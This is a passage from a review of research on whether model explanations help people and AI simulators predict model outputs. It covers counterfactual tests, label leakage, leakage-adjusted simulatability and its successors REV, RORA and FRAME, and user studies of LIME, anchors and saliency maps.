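A counterfactual test measures how well explanations help predict a model's answers to the particular edited questions the experimenter chose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) kept the explanations fixed and varied the edits. For example, they turned "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car, and "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" How much the explanations helped depended on the type of edit, and the edits that produced the largest gains for one AI simulator did not always do so for another. Hong and Roth treat edits that yield larger gains as a more informative test, but picking edits for that reason would make explanations look more useful than they are on other inputs.

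Mayne and colleagues identify three general faults in how earlier studies chose counterfactual inputs.

**Edits that are too small.** Many studies change one feature at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together. Rudin's rules predict arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. Changing the age to 30 removes that prediction, and changing the number of offences to five leaves it in place. Someone could get both of these right and still not know what happens when both features change. (The rules predict arrest.)

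Edited inputs can be unlike real data. Hase and Bansal's program replaced words in each review with related words, generated 10,000 versions and picked one at random from those that produced the output they needed. One edited review described a film as "vibrant with devoid events". They accept that no real review would read like this, but argue that such inputs are still of interest because the model will produce an output for them. Mayne and colleagues give a medical example, in which an earlier method changed a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but left in place the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. How well people predict a model's output for an impossible patient is a poor guide to how well they could predict its output in a clinic.

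Some edited questions are so distant from the original that they test outside knowledge. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used language models to write new questions related to each explanation. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues point out that the explanation doesn't tell a simulator what weight the model would assign to the bill.

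Chen and colleagues tried to control for this by having people discard any question whose answer they couldn't infer from the explanation. On a set of yes/no questions, people kept 53% to 59% of the questions that the language models wrote. The score was the accuracy on the kept questions, with no baseline. It covers only the cases where people thought the explanation applied, and they sometimes disagreed about which those were. After reading an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some people thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others didn't.

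People could also use common knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation. From "omnivores can use chopsticks", they could infer that the model would answer yes for pigs. If the model did not treat pigs as omnivores, it might answer no, and the prediction would count as wrong even though the model's answer was consistent with its explanation.

To avoid impossible patients, Mayne and colleagues used real records as counterfactual inputs. For most of their datasets, they paired each record with others that differed from it in one or two features. This doesn't establish how different a counterfactual should be from the original. The NSG fell as they raised the limit on differing features from one to three to five.

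When an edit changes several features at once, it is also unclear which change affected the model's output, so Karvonen and colleagues removed such edits. Removing them suits a test of whether an explanation names the right cause, but Mayne and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation helps people predict the model on realistic inputs.

Karvonen and colleagues also removed cases where trivial rewording changed the output for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna. They argue that no current explanation could help anyone predict such changes. Leaving these cases out makes the test of explanations fairer, but the score doesn't measure how predictable the model is when its behaviour is unstable.

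## Explanations that give away the model's answer

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the model's output on the item a simulator has to predict, so the simulator can predict it without understanding the model. A LIME list can leak the label through the sum of its weights, and the display Hase and Bansal gave participants also printed the predicted output.

Written rationales can also give away the model's answer. The question about marathon runners offered three answers (passing out, death and exhaustion), and the model's rationale ended with the word "exhausted". Other rationales give away the answer through their form. SNLI, a dataset used in much of this research, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a pair about a running girl and a boy who hits a wall, one model wrote "A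 girl is not a boy", which suggests a contradiction even to someone who has seen neither sentence.

If simulators see an explanation that gives away the model's answer beside the item, a forward test mostly measures whether they can read the answer in the explanation. A model whose explanations only stated its answer, such as "the answer is C", would get a nearly perfect score.

But an explanation that leaks the answer isn't necessarily a bad one, since a good reason for an answer usually lets the reader work out the answer. Hase and colleagues estimated how often this happens with human-written explanations from CoS-E, a collection for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and e-SNLI, a similar collection for SNLI. An AI simulator could pick the right answer from the explanation alone about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI, so throwing out every leaking explanation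 would leave few to study.

### Keeping the answer out of the test

One remedy is to explain some inputs and test simulators on others, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test, but explanations that fit only one decision then get little credit.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, automated this remedy. They trained AI simulators on film reviews with a model's labels, highlighting the words that supposedly mattered most, and then tested them on reviews without highlights. They also tried to cheat their own test by highlighting the first 10% of the words if the model's label was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. These highlights reveal every label but don't explain why the model chose it.

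The rigged highlights mostly did not help. After training on 2,000 reviews, one simulator matched the model on 92.6% of test reviews without highlights and on 88.3% with the rigged ones. A weaker simulator improved from 71.1% to 77.4%, but highlighting random words raised it to 75.8%, so the code itself probably contributed little. The method needs far more training examples than people would be willing to study. Pruthi and colleagues used it only to compare explanations of the same format, and they say comparing highlights with written rationales would need further work.

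A second remedy is to test simulators on counterfactual inputs, which are edited versions of the original input. The explanation can then include the original answer, because the simulator has to predict the model's answer to the edited input. The drawback is that the result depends on which edits the experimenter chooses.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, went further and removed the simulator, so the explanation can't leak the answer to it. Their method uses the explanation to rewrite the input, then runs the explained model on the result. Suppose the model accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" as a description of a picture, and the explanation is "The dog is an animal." The method produces "The animal is barking at the girl." If the model rejects the new sentence, its behaviour doesn't fit the explanation.

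This approach works only for tasks like SNLI, where the answer is a logical relation between two statements. The rewriting can also go wrong, as when crude substitution turns "the boy is outside", explained by the fact that tire swings usually hang outside, into "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues used a language model to avoid such errors, and found that their score tracked whether the model's answers agreed with people's on rewritten sentences. But they had left out cases where most people disagreed with the answer that the logic required, and the result did not hold when they included those cases.

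### How leakage-adjusted simulatability works

Hase and colleagues kept the explanation next to the test item and instead adjusted the score for leakage. Their measure is leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They also used a modified version of it as a target for training models to explain themselves.

Their simulator was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they trained to predict the explained model's outputs. For each test item it makes three predictions:

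1. It predicts the output from the input alone. This is the baseline.
2. It predicts the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. It predicts the output from the input and the explanation together.

During training, Hase and colleagues randomly hid the input, the explanation, or neither, so that one simulator could learn to predict from either one alone or from both. Without this step, simulators relied too much on explanations and did poorly when they saw only the input. That would have lowered the baseline and made the explanations look more useful than they were.

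Each prediction scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The calculation is then:

gain on one item = score from input and explanation − score from input alone

LAS₁ = average gain over leaking items

LAS₀ = average gain over non-leaking items

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) ÷ 2

The gain on an item is 1 if the explanation changed a wrong prediction to a right one, −1 if it changed a right prediction to a wrong one, and 0 if it made no difference. The averages for leaking and non-leaking explanations get equal weight because leaking explanations are usually far more numerous and would otherwise dominate the result.

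Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. They raise the simulator's accuracy by 2 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10.

| Group | Items | Gain in points | Net change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | +2 | +18 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | −10 | −10 |
| All items | 1,000 | +0.8 | +8 |

The raw gain is 8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 points, so the explanations look slightly helpful. But LAS is (2 − 10) ÷ 2 = −4 points, so they look harmful. The scores differ because the raw gain is the simulator's improvement across all 1,000 explanations, while LAS is what the improvement would be if half of the explanations leaked.

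### What the scores showed

Hase and colleagues applied LAS to human explanations and to four kinds of model, all built from T5. For the human explanations, the simulator had to predict the answers people had given. The second dataset's questions come from CommonsenseQA, the set that CoS-E explains. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and "accuracy" is the simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

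| Who explains, and how | LAS, SNLI | Accuracy, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.4% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.1% |
| One model answers, and explains without using its answer | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.7% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.1% |
| One model answers, then explains that answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.3% |
| One model explains the input, and another uses this to answer | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.9% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.2% |
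| One model argues for every option, and another picks one | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.8% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.5% |

Accuracy alone would have been misleading. On CommonsenseQA, simulators were more accurate with explanations from the model that answered first and then explained than with any others, including human explanations. But that model's LAS was close to zero, which suggests that its explanations helped mainly by giving the answer away.

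In all four comparisons, models that argued for a particular answer had higher LAS than comparable models that explained without one. In three of them, the intervals overlapped barely or not at all. The model that explained without using its own answer had the lowest scores, and its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. The model that argued for every option scored about as well as people, but this means only that its explanations had a similar effect on T5.

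The scores also depend on the random starting point and the choice of simulator. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything from two other random starting points, the human score on SNLI was 1.68 in one run and 5.34 in the other, and the worst model's score rose from −15.83 to about −5. When they replaced T5 with RoBERTa, another language model, as the simulator, the human score fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with an interval that includes zero. The claim that human explanations help on SNLI therefore holds with T5 but not clearly with RoBERTa.

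### Checking the scores against people

To check whether T5 was a fair substitute for a person, three of the researchers acted as the simulator on 600 items. For each item, one saw only the input, one saw only the explanation and one saw both, for a total of 1,800 predictions. The items included explanations written by people and by the model that argued for every option.

T5's classifications of which explanations leaked matched the researchers' fairly well, agreeing on 468 of the 600 items with a rank correlation of 0.53. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) Most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 missed. Of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking, 87 gave the answer away to a person.

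The gains for T5 and for people matched less closely on individual items, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Explanations helped T5 on 159 items but helped people on only 50 of these, often because people had already guessed the answer from the input. Some explanations also led T5 to wrong predictions but didn't confuse people. LAS from an AI simulator therefore gives some indication of how explanations affect people, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular explanation will help someone.

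Hase and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk workers score explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they supported the answer, and kept 902 responses. The ratings showed no clear relationship with LAS. On CommonsenseQA, for example, leaking explanations that helped T5 averaged 2.58, and those that made no difference averaged 2.65.

The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could get the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that leaked the answer in this way had an average rating of 2.58 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 2.44 for the rest, and 3.21 on SNLI, compared with 3.02. These differences are small but statistically significant in a regression analysis. People may find an explanation more satisfying when it points clearly to one answer.

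### Where the adjustment fails

The equal weighting gives a few items great influence. In the example with 1,000 explanations, each non-leaking item counts nine times as much as a leaking one. If 97% of explanations leak, as on e-SNLI, each non-leaking item counts about 32 times as much, and half of the score depends on 3% of the data. The expert check suggests that T5 wrongly classifies many of those items as non-leaking.

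Pruthi and colleagues point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because there is no non-leaking group to average. If all but one leak, they argue, worthless explanations can get a high score. Suppose that 999 explanations just state the answer and that the simulator's baseline accuracy on those items is 70%. LAS₁ is then 30 points. LAS₀ is 100, 0 or −100, depending on whether the remaining explanation corrects the simulator, makes no difference or misleads it. LAS, the average of the two, is therefore 65, 15 or −35.

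The example also shows a more basic problem. LAS limits the weight of leaking explanations but doesn't remove the benefit of the leak. An explanation that only states the answer still gets full credit within its group whenever the simulator would otherwise have been wrong. Sia and colleagues found a case of this when they generated explanations from the label alone, without the picture or the sentence. These explanations scored 0.068 on LAS, higher than the 0.047 for explanations generated from all the information.

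Another difficulty is that LAS judges leakage by whether the simulator can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. With three options, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess correctly about a third of the time, and those explanations count as leaking. A more knowledgeable simulator will work out more answers from the same explanations, so more of them will count as leaking. In one example, the question was where there is likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant, and the person who chose New York City explained that "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." T5 got the answer from this explanation alone, but the human simulator did not, perhaps because the sentence seems to rule that answer out.

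Grouping explanations by whether they leak the answer can also separate good explanations from bad ones. One person answered that people buy more products during an economic boom and gave the explanation "being able to use", which was one of the wrong options. This explanation counts as non-leaking because it points the simulator to the wrong answer. A low LAS₀ may therefore show only that the non-leaking group contains the worst explanations.

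Hase and colleagues tested whether the sharp division into two groups mattered. They replaced it with the simulator's estimated probability of the right answer, sorted explanations into up to 100 levels of leakage, and found that LAS usually changed by less than one point. The choice of cutoff therefore has little effect on LAS, but the probabilities still come from the same simulator.

### Later alternatives

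Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much an explanation adds to a sentence that merely combines the question with the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, this empty sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one language model to predict the answer from the empty sentence and another to predict it from the empty sentence plus the explanation. The score for an item is:

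REV = log(probability of the answer with the explanation) − log(probability without it)

If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log(1.6), or about 0.47 with natural logarithms. An explanation that only repeats the empty sentence should score close to zero. When Chen and colleagues compared four sources of explanations for CommonsenseQA, REV ranked them in the same order as human judges did, whereas LAS reversed the bottom two.

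REV runs into trouble when the empty sentence already settles the answer, because there is then almost nothing left for an explanation to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, make this criticism and try to remove the leak itself. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are treated as likely leaks, since a small model is more likely to pick up shortcuts than reasoning.
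2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer in turn, while the correct answer stays the same. The suspect words are now useless as clues.
3. A third model learns to predict the answer from all these versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. Its score is the improvement in log probability over a model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, and ECQA, a newer set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. One StrategyQA question is about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation consists of facts, such as that people can ride horses. They compared it with the same facts followed by "The answer is True", with a restatement of the question and answer, and with the bare answer. A good measure should score the first two similarly and well above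 the other two. They also included an unadjusted gain from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), which scores predictions against the correct answer. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and measure | Human explanation | Human explanation plus answer | Restatement | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, unadjusted gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
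| StrategyQA, LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| StrategyQA, REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| StrategyQA, RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| ECQA, unadjusted gain | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |
| ECQA, LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| ECQA, REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| ECQA, RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

Only RORA gave the desired order on both datasets. REV did so on ECQA but ranked the bare answer highest on StrategyQA. On ECQA, LAS favoured the bare answer by a wider margin than the unadjusted gain did, so its adjustment made the problem worse.

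RORA also has limitations. Its correlation with human judgements of individual explanations was 0.36, far better than REV's 0.05 but still modest. If the penalty is too strong, the third model ignores useful content too, and every score falls towards zero. Neither RORA nor REV checks whether an explanation is true. These tests of human explanations also used correct answers as the target, so a high score shows that an explanation contains a useful argument for the answer, but doesn't show that it would help anyone predict a particular model.

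*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different fault. Most AI simulators have been trained on a great deal of other text, which makes it hard to separate what the explanation contributes from what the simulator had already learned. Chan and colleagues therefore trained simulators from scratch. On e-SNLI, revealing the explained model's answer raised the accuracy of these simulators by 55 points, but raised that of ordinary simulators by only 9, because they could already predict most answers. To create a similar condition for five human participants, the researchers replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp") so that the participants couldn't draw on what they knew.

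FRAME does not correct for leakage. It treats the model's bare answer as the ideal explanation and requires a good measure to score it highest, whereas RORA is designed to score such an explanation low. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a bare answer reveals very little about how a model reasons, and conclude that researchers need measures that go beyond how well an explanation matches the answer.

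## Which kinds of explanation have helped people predict models

In some of the first experiments, people could see the explanation of an output while they tried to predict it, so label leakage may account for part of the results. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, paid crowdworkers to guess the output of a small neural network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and newsgroup messages as about Christianity or atheism. Each text had 10 or 20 highlighted words, which were chosen at random, by LIME, by deleting each word in turn to see how much the network's confidence fell ("word omission"), or by a saliency method that estimates the effect of a slight change to each word.

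| Source of the highlighted words | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 variants of the text | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 variants of the text | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Saliency | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The highlights helped people guess the network's output even when the network was wrong. When it labelled a positive review as negative, people correctly guessed its output 78.1% of the time after seeing ten words chosen by omission, compared with 35.5% after seeing ten random words.

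But the methods highlighted only words that supported the network's output. In a disappointed review of a Steve Martin film, these included "funniest" and "hilarious", so a reader could guess "positive" from the highlights without learning how the network would treat another review. There was also no group without highlights. If random highlights mislead people, as they may, the gap of about 33 points between saliency and random words on film reviews overstates how much good highlights help.

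*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) found that none of the existing kinds of explanation helped people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about pictures, though people did better than chance and improved with practice. They could see saliency maps, which mark the important parts of a picture, during both practice and the test. Leakage was probably a smaller problem than in Nguyen's experiment, because these maps rarely reveal the model's answer.

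### Anchors against LIME

The best early result came from the 2018 paper that introduced anchors, if-then rules that specify which features are enough to keep an output the same. Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted three kinds of model output: whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether someone released from prison would be arrested again, and the answers to questions about two pictures. They made predictions before seeing any explanations and again after seeing one.

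Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when they were very confident and to answer "I don't know" otherwise. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, so its values are approximate.

| Task | Explanation | Items answered | Correct among those answered | Correct among all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| Income | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
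| Income | Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| Rearrest | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| Rearrest | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Picture 1 | None | 39.8% | 61.5% | 24% |
| Picture 1 | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41% |
| Picture 1 | Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Picture 2 | None | 30.8% | 68.4% | 21% |
| Picture 2 | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41% |
| Picture 2 | Anchor | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27% |

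Students with anchors were almost always right when they answered, but they skipped most of the items. Students with LIME got more items right on every task. Someone who can refer difficult cases to a colleague may still prefer anchors, because the rule makes clear when it doesn't apply. Someone who had to predict every case would have done better with LIME on these tasks.

Students also made predictions faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds each on the income task compared with 28.5 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. After a second explanation, anchors lost their accuracy advantage on the income task, where students who answered were right 87.4% of the time with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. Anchors kept their advantage on the rearrest task, with 95.8% accuracy compared with 72.9% for LIME.

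### Five kinds of explanation under stricter conditions

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to avoid the faults of these earlier tests. They hid explanations of the test outputs, measured a baseline without explanations and required an answer to every item. They also balanced the items so that the model was right on half of them, so people couldn't succeed by giving the true label.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three of them and tested ten of the others a second time, with a new dataset and a new kind of explanation. This gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. Some tests used the film-review classifier, and others used a neural network that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000.

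Each test covered one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, prototypes, paths across the decision boundary, or a composite of all four. The table shows the simulatability gain in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Two columns divide the predictions by data, and two divide the same predictions by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
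|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on census data by 11.25 points (p = .014), and prototypes raised it on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032). These p-values are the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect. Baseline accuracy on census data averaged about 71%, so the largest possible gain was about 29 points, and LIME achieved a little under 40% of it.

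With twenty comparisons and the usual threshold of .05, about one would appear significant by chance even if no explanation worked. Neither of the two significant results would pass a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of comparisons. The intervals are also wide, so the other explanations may have had useful effects that the experiment was too small to detect.

The composite did no better than the methods it combined. On census data, its estimated gain was the lowest of the five. People also rated explanations on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". On the same data, they gave the composite 5.10 out of 7, second only to LIME at 5.36, and gave prototypes the lowest rating, 4.20.

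Ratings were not clearly related to prediction accuracy in the counterfactual test. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points on census data. Both intervals include zero, but they don't rule out a modest relationship.

### Letting people experiment with the model

Perhaps people need to try out their ideas about a model rather than just read explanations. Arora and colleagues let 173 people test their ideas on models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can tell the two apart only about 60% of the time, so the participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

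Participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each training review, they guessed the model's output and then saw the answer, the model's confidence and, in most groups, highlighted words. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence. The output, confidence and highlights updated as they typed. They could rephrase the review but not change the experience it described, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff. The test reviews followed the same steps without explanations.

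One model was a linear classifier, and the explanation was its weights. The other was BERT, a large neural network for processing text. Some of the explanations for BERT came from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that calculates how much each word contributed to the output. Others came from a linear student model that Arora and colleagues trained on BERT's outputs. The student matched BERT on 88.2% of a separate collection of reviews. One group saw the student's weights on the words in each review. Another also saw "global cue words", the 20 words that counted most towards each label across all reviews.

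| Model | Explanation during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Test outputs that people changed by editing | Average drop in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
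| BERT | Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT | Student's weights and global cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation clearly improved people's predictions, even for the linear model. Arora and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than earlier negative results, because people saw the model's output on an average of about 225 different inputs.

People who had seen the cue words did get better at editing. After adjusting for differences between groups of participants, they changed BERT's output 18.7 percentage points more often than people who had seen no explanation (interval 10.8 to 26.6). They also lowered its confidence by 14.3 points more. Even during the test, when the list was no longer visible, about one in five of their edits used a cue word. People could still watch the confidence change as they typed, so the test measured how well they searched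 for an edit as well as what they had learned.

The evidence for the linear model is weaker. Arora and colleagues describe the extra drop in confidence as statistically significant, but the interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points and so includes zero.

### Pictures

Some image studies have found larger gains. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of saliency map with 1,150 people recruited online. They used three pairs of categories, with about 240 people in the final analysis of each:

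- Huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background, as in the 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.
- Leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart.
- Red foxes and kit foxes, which a widely used image classifier often confuses.

Each person studied five pictures with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures shown without explanations. They did this three times and could look back at the pictures they had studied. Each group saw a different kind of map. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model, in case any highlighting made people pay more attention.

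The table gives average accuracy over the three tests. An asterisk marks results that were significantly better than no map.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map, unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
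| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap of the areas that contributed to an output, raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by about 21 points on huskies and wolves. No map helped on foxes. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. Plain gradients gave one of the smallest gains on huskies and wolves and one of the largest on leaves.

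Colin and colleagues' explanation for the failure on foxes resembles Rudin's objection that saliency maps show where the important part of a picture is but not what about it matters. When a map highlights the snow behind a husky, the viewer can see that it is snow, but when it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to their width, their shape or something else. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two categories of each pair. Maps helped less when these areas looked more alike, and on foxes they looked very alike for every method. Neither the complexity of the maps nor a standard automated measure of their faithfulness explained the failure. But the result rests on only three pairs of categories, which differ in other ways too.

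Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found in *HIVE* that people can struggle to recognise a model's output even when the explanation contains it. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a picture of a bird with four explanations, one for each of four possible species, and had to choose the one the model had picked. They weren't given the species' names, so they had only the explanations to go on, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

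One of the models, BagNet, produces a heatmap of the evidence for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Participants therefore only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They managed this 50.4% of the time when BagNet had identified the bird correctly and 30.0% when it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 69.2% and 53.6%. Several of BagNet's maps apparently looked much the same to the participants. Participants didn't have to predict outputs for new pictures, so the task shows how well people can read these explanations rather than what they learn from them.

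Kim and colleagues also tested two models that compare parts of a picture with prototypes. Here participants had to choose the correct species, and the researchers used only birds that the model had identified correctly. Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which adds up similarities to many prototypes, and 33.8% of the time with ProtoTree, which arranges the comparisons in a decision tree. They scored 86.5% on questions about a simple tree, so the tree format wasn't the main obstacle. But their ratings of how similar the birds' parts were to ProtoTree's prototypes had almost no correlation with the model's own scores (0.06).

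The display may also have contributed to these results. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by species, which many such models don't do. A fuller display would have been closer to the model, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's 511 decision points overwhelming.

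People also tended to believe wrong outputs when an explanation came with them. In another task, participants saw one output at a time and judged whether it was correct. Depending on the method, they accepted between 53.6% and 67.2% of the wrong bird identifications.

### More recent comparisons

Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INTERROLANG*, built a chat system that lets people ask for several kinds of explanation in turn: highlighted words, written rationales, similar examples and edits intended to change the model's output. In a test, participants saw explanations in random order until they felt ready to guess the output, which took about four turns. They were right in 94.7% of cases where they had seen a written rationale and 85.0% where they had seen an edit.

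These figures are weak evidence of which kind works best. The study had only six participants, four of whom co-wrote the paper, and no baseline without explanations. Participants usually saw several kinds of explanation before each guess, and every explanation was about the output they had to guess.

Since then, many researchers have turned to AI simulators instead of people. Poché and colleagues note that controlled studies with people are hard to scale up, and Sun compares types of explanation using a trained model. Hong and Roth tested both people and AI models in 2026, but only on language models' explanations of themselves. Rawshan, Wang and Lim compared trees with weights directly in their 2026 wine and mushroom experiment and found that the better format depended on the data.

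### What separates the successes from the failures

These studies differ in many ways, so comparing them can only suggest why some explanations worked. One likely factor is whether the same features recur across inputs. Every record in the census data has the same twelve attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. LIME's five weights therefore cover a large part of the record, and what people learn about marital status from one person may apply to another. Film reviews share far fewer words, so learning that "sucks" has a negative weight doesn't help people predict the model's output on a review without that word.

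Recurring features don't guarantee that an explanation will help people predict a model. The rearrest data in the study of anchors also had a fixed set of attributes, but when students answered, they were right 72.9% of the time after seeing two LIME explanations, down from 83.1% before seeing any. People also couldn't predict Arora and colleagues' linear model, which gave each word the same weight wherever it appeared but had far more words than anyone could learn from 20 reviews.

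People also need to know which prediction a feature supports. Nguyen's network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews because of the films in its training data. When the highlighted words for one review included both names, most people guessed the wrong label. In another case, the network classified a message from the atheism newsgroup as Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thanks", "question" and "seminary". People read the message and guessed atheism. The highlights showed which words mattered to the network, but for most of those words, only someone who knew how often each appeared in the two newsgroups could have worked out the label. The fox pictures may have presented a similar problem.

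Counterfactual tests also check whether an explanation shows what would change the output. In an example from Hase and Bansal, a review began "Pretty much sucks", and the edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME's baseline and its weights on the two kept words added up to 1.04, while its weight on "sucks" was only −0.23. Even if "bothers" had the same weight as "sucks", the total would stay well above one half, so a reader could work out that the label would remain positive.

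For the bittersweet film, none of the explanations let people see that the edit would change the label. The anchor showed what was enough to keep the label positive, but not what would make it negative. The prototype was a review that praised a director for handling a screenplay's "sappier elements", and the explanation marked no words as important to the match. The decision-boundary explanation described an edit that would make the label negative, but its replacement words were different from those in the test edit. People had no way to tell whether that difference would affect the model's label.

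An explanation of this kind therefore has to describe changes that apply beyond a single example. Each decision-boundary explanation gave one edit that changed the output, and the gain on counterfactual tests was only 2.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Arora and colleagues' cue words applied to any hotel review, and they helped people change BERT's outputs but not predict them. This is possibly because a person can weaken the case for a label by changing a few words, but has to weigh all the words together to predict the model's label.

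## Sample size, practice effects and choice of participants

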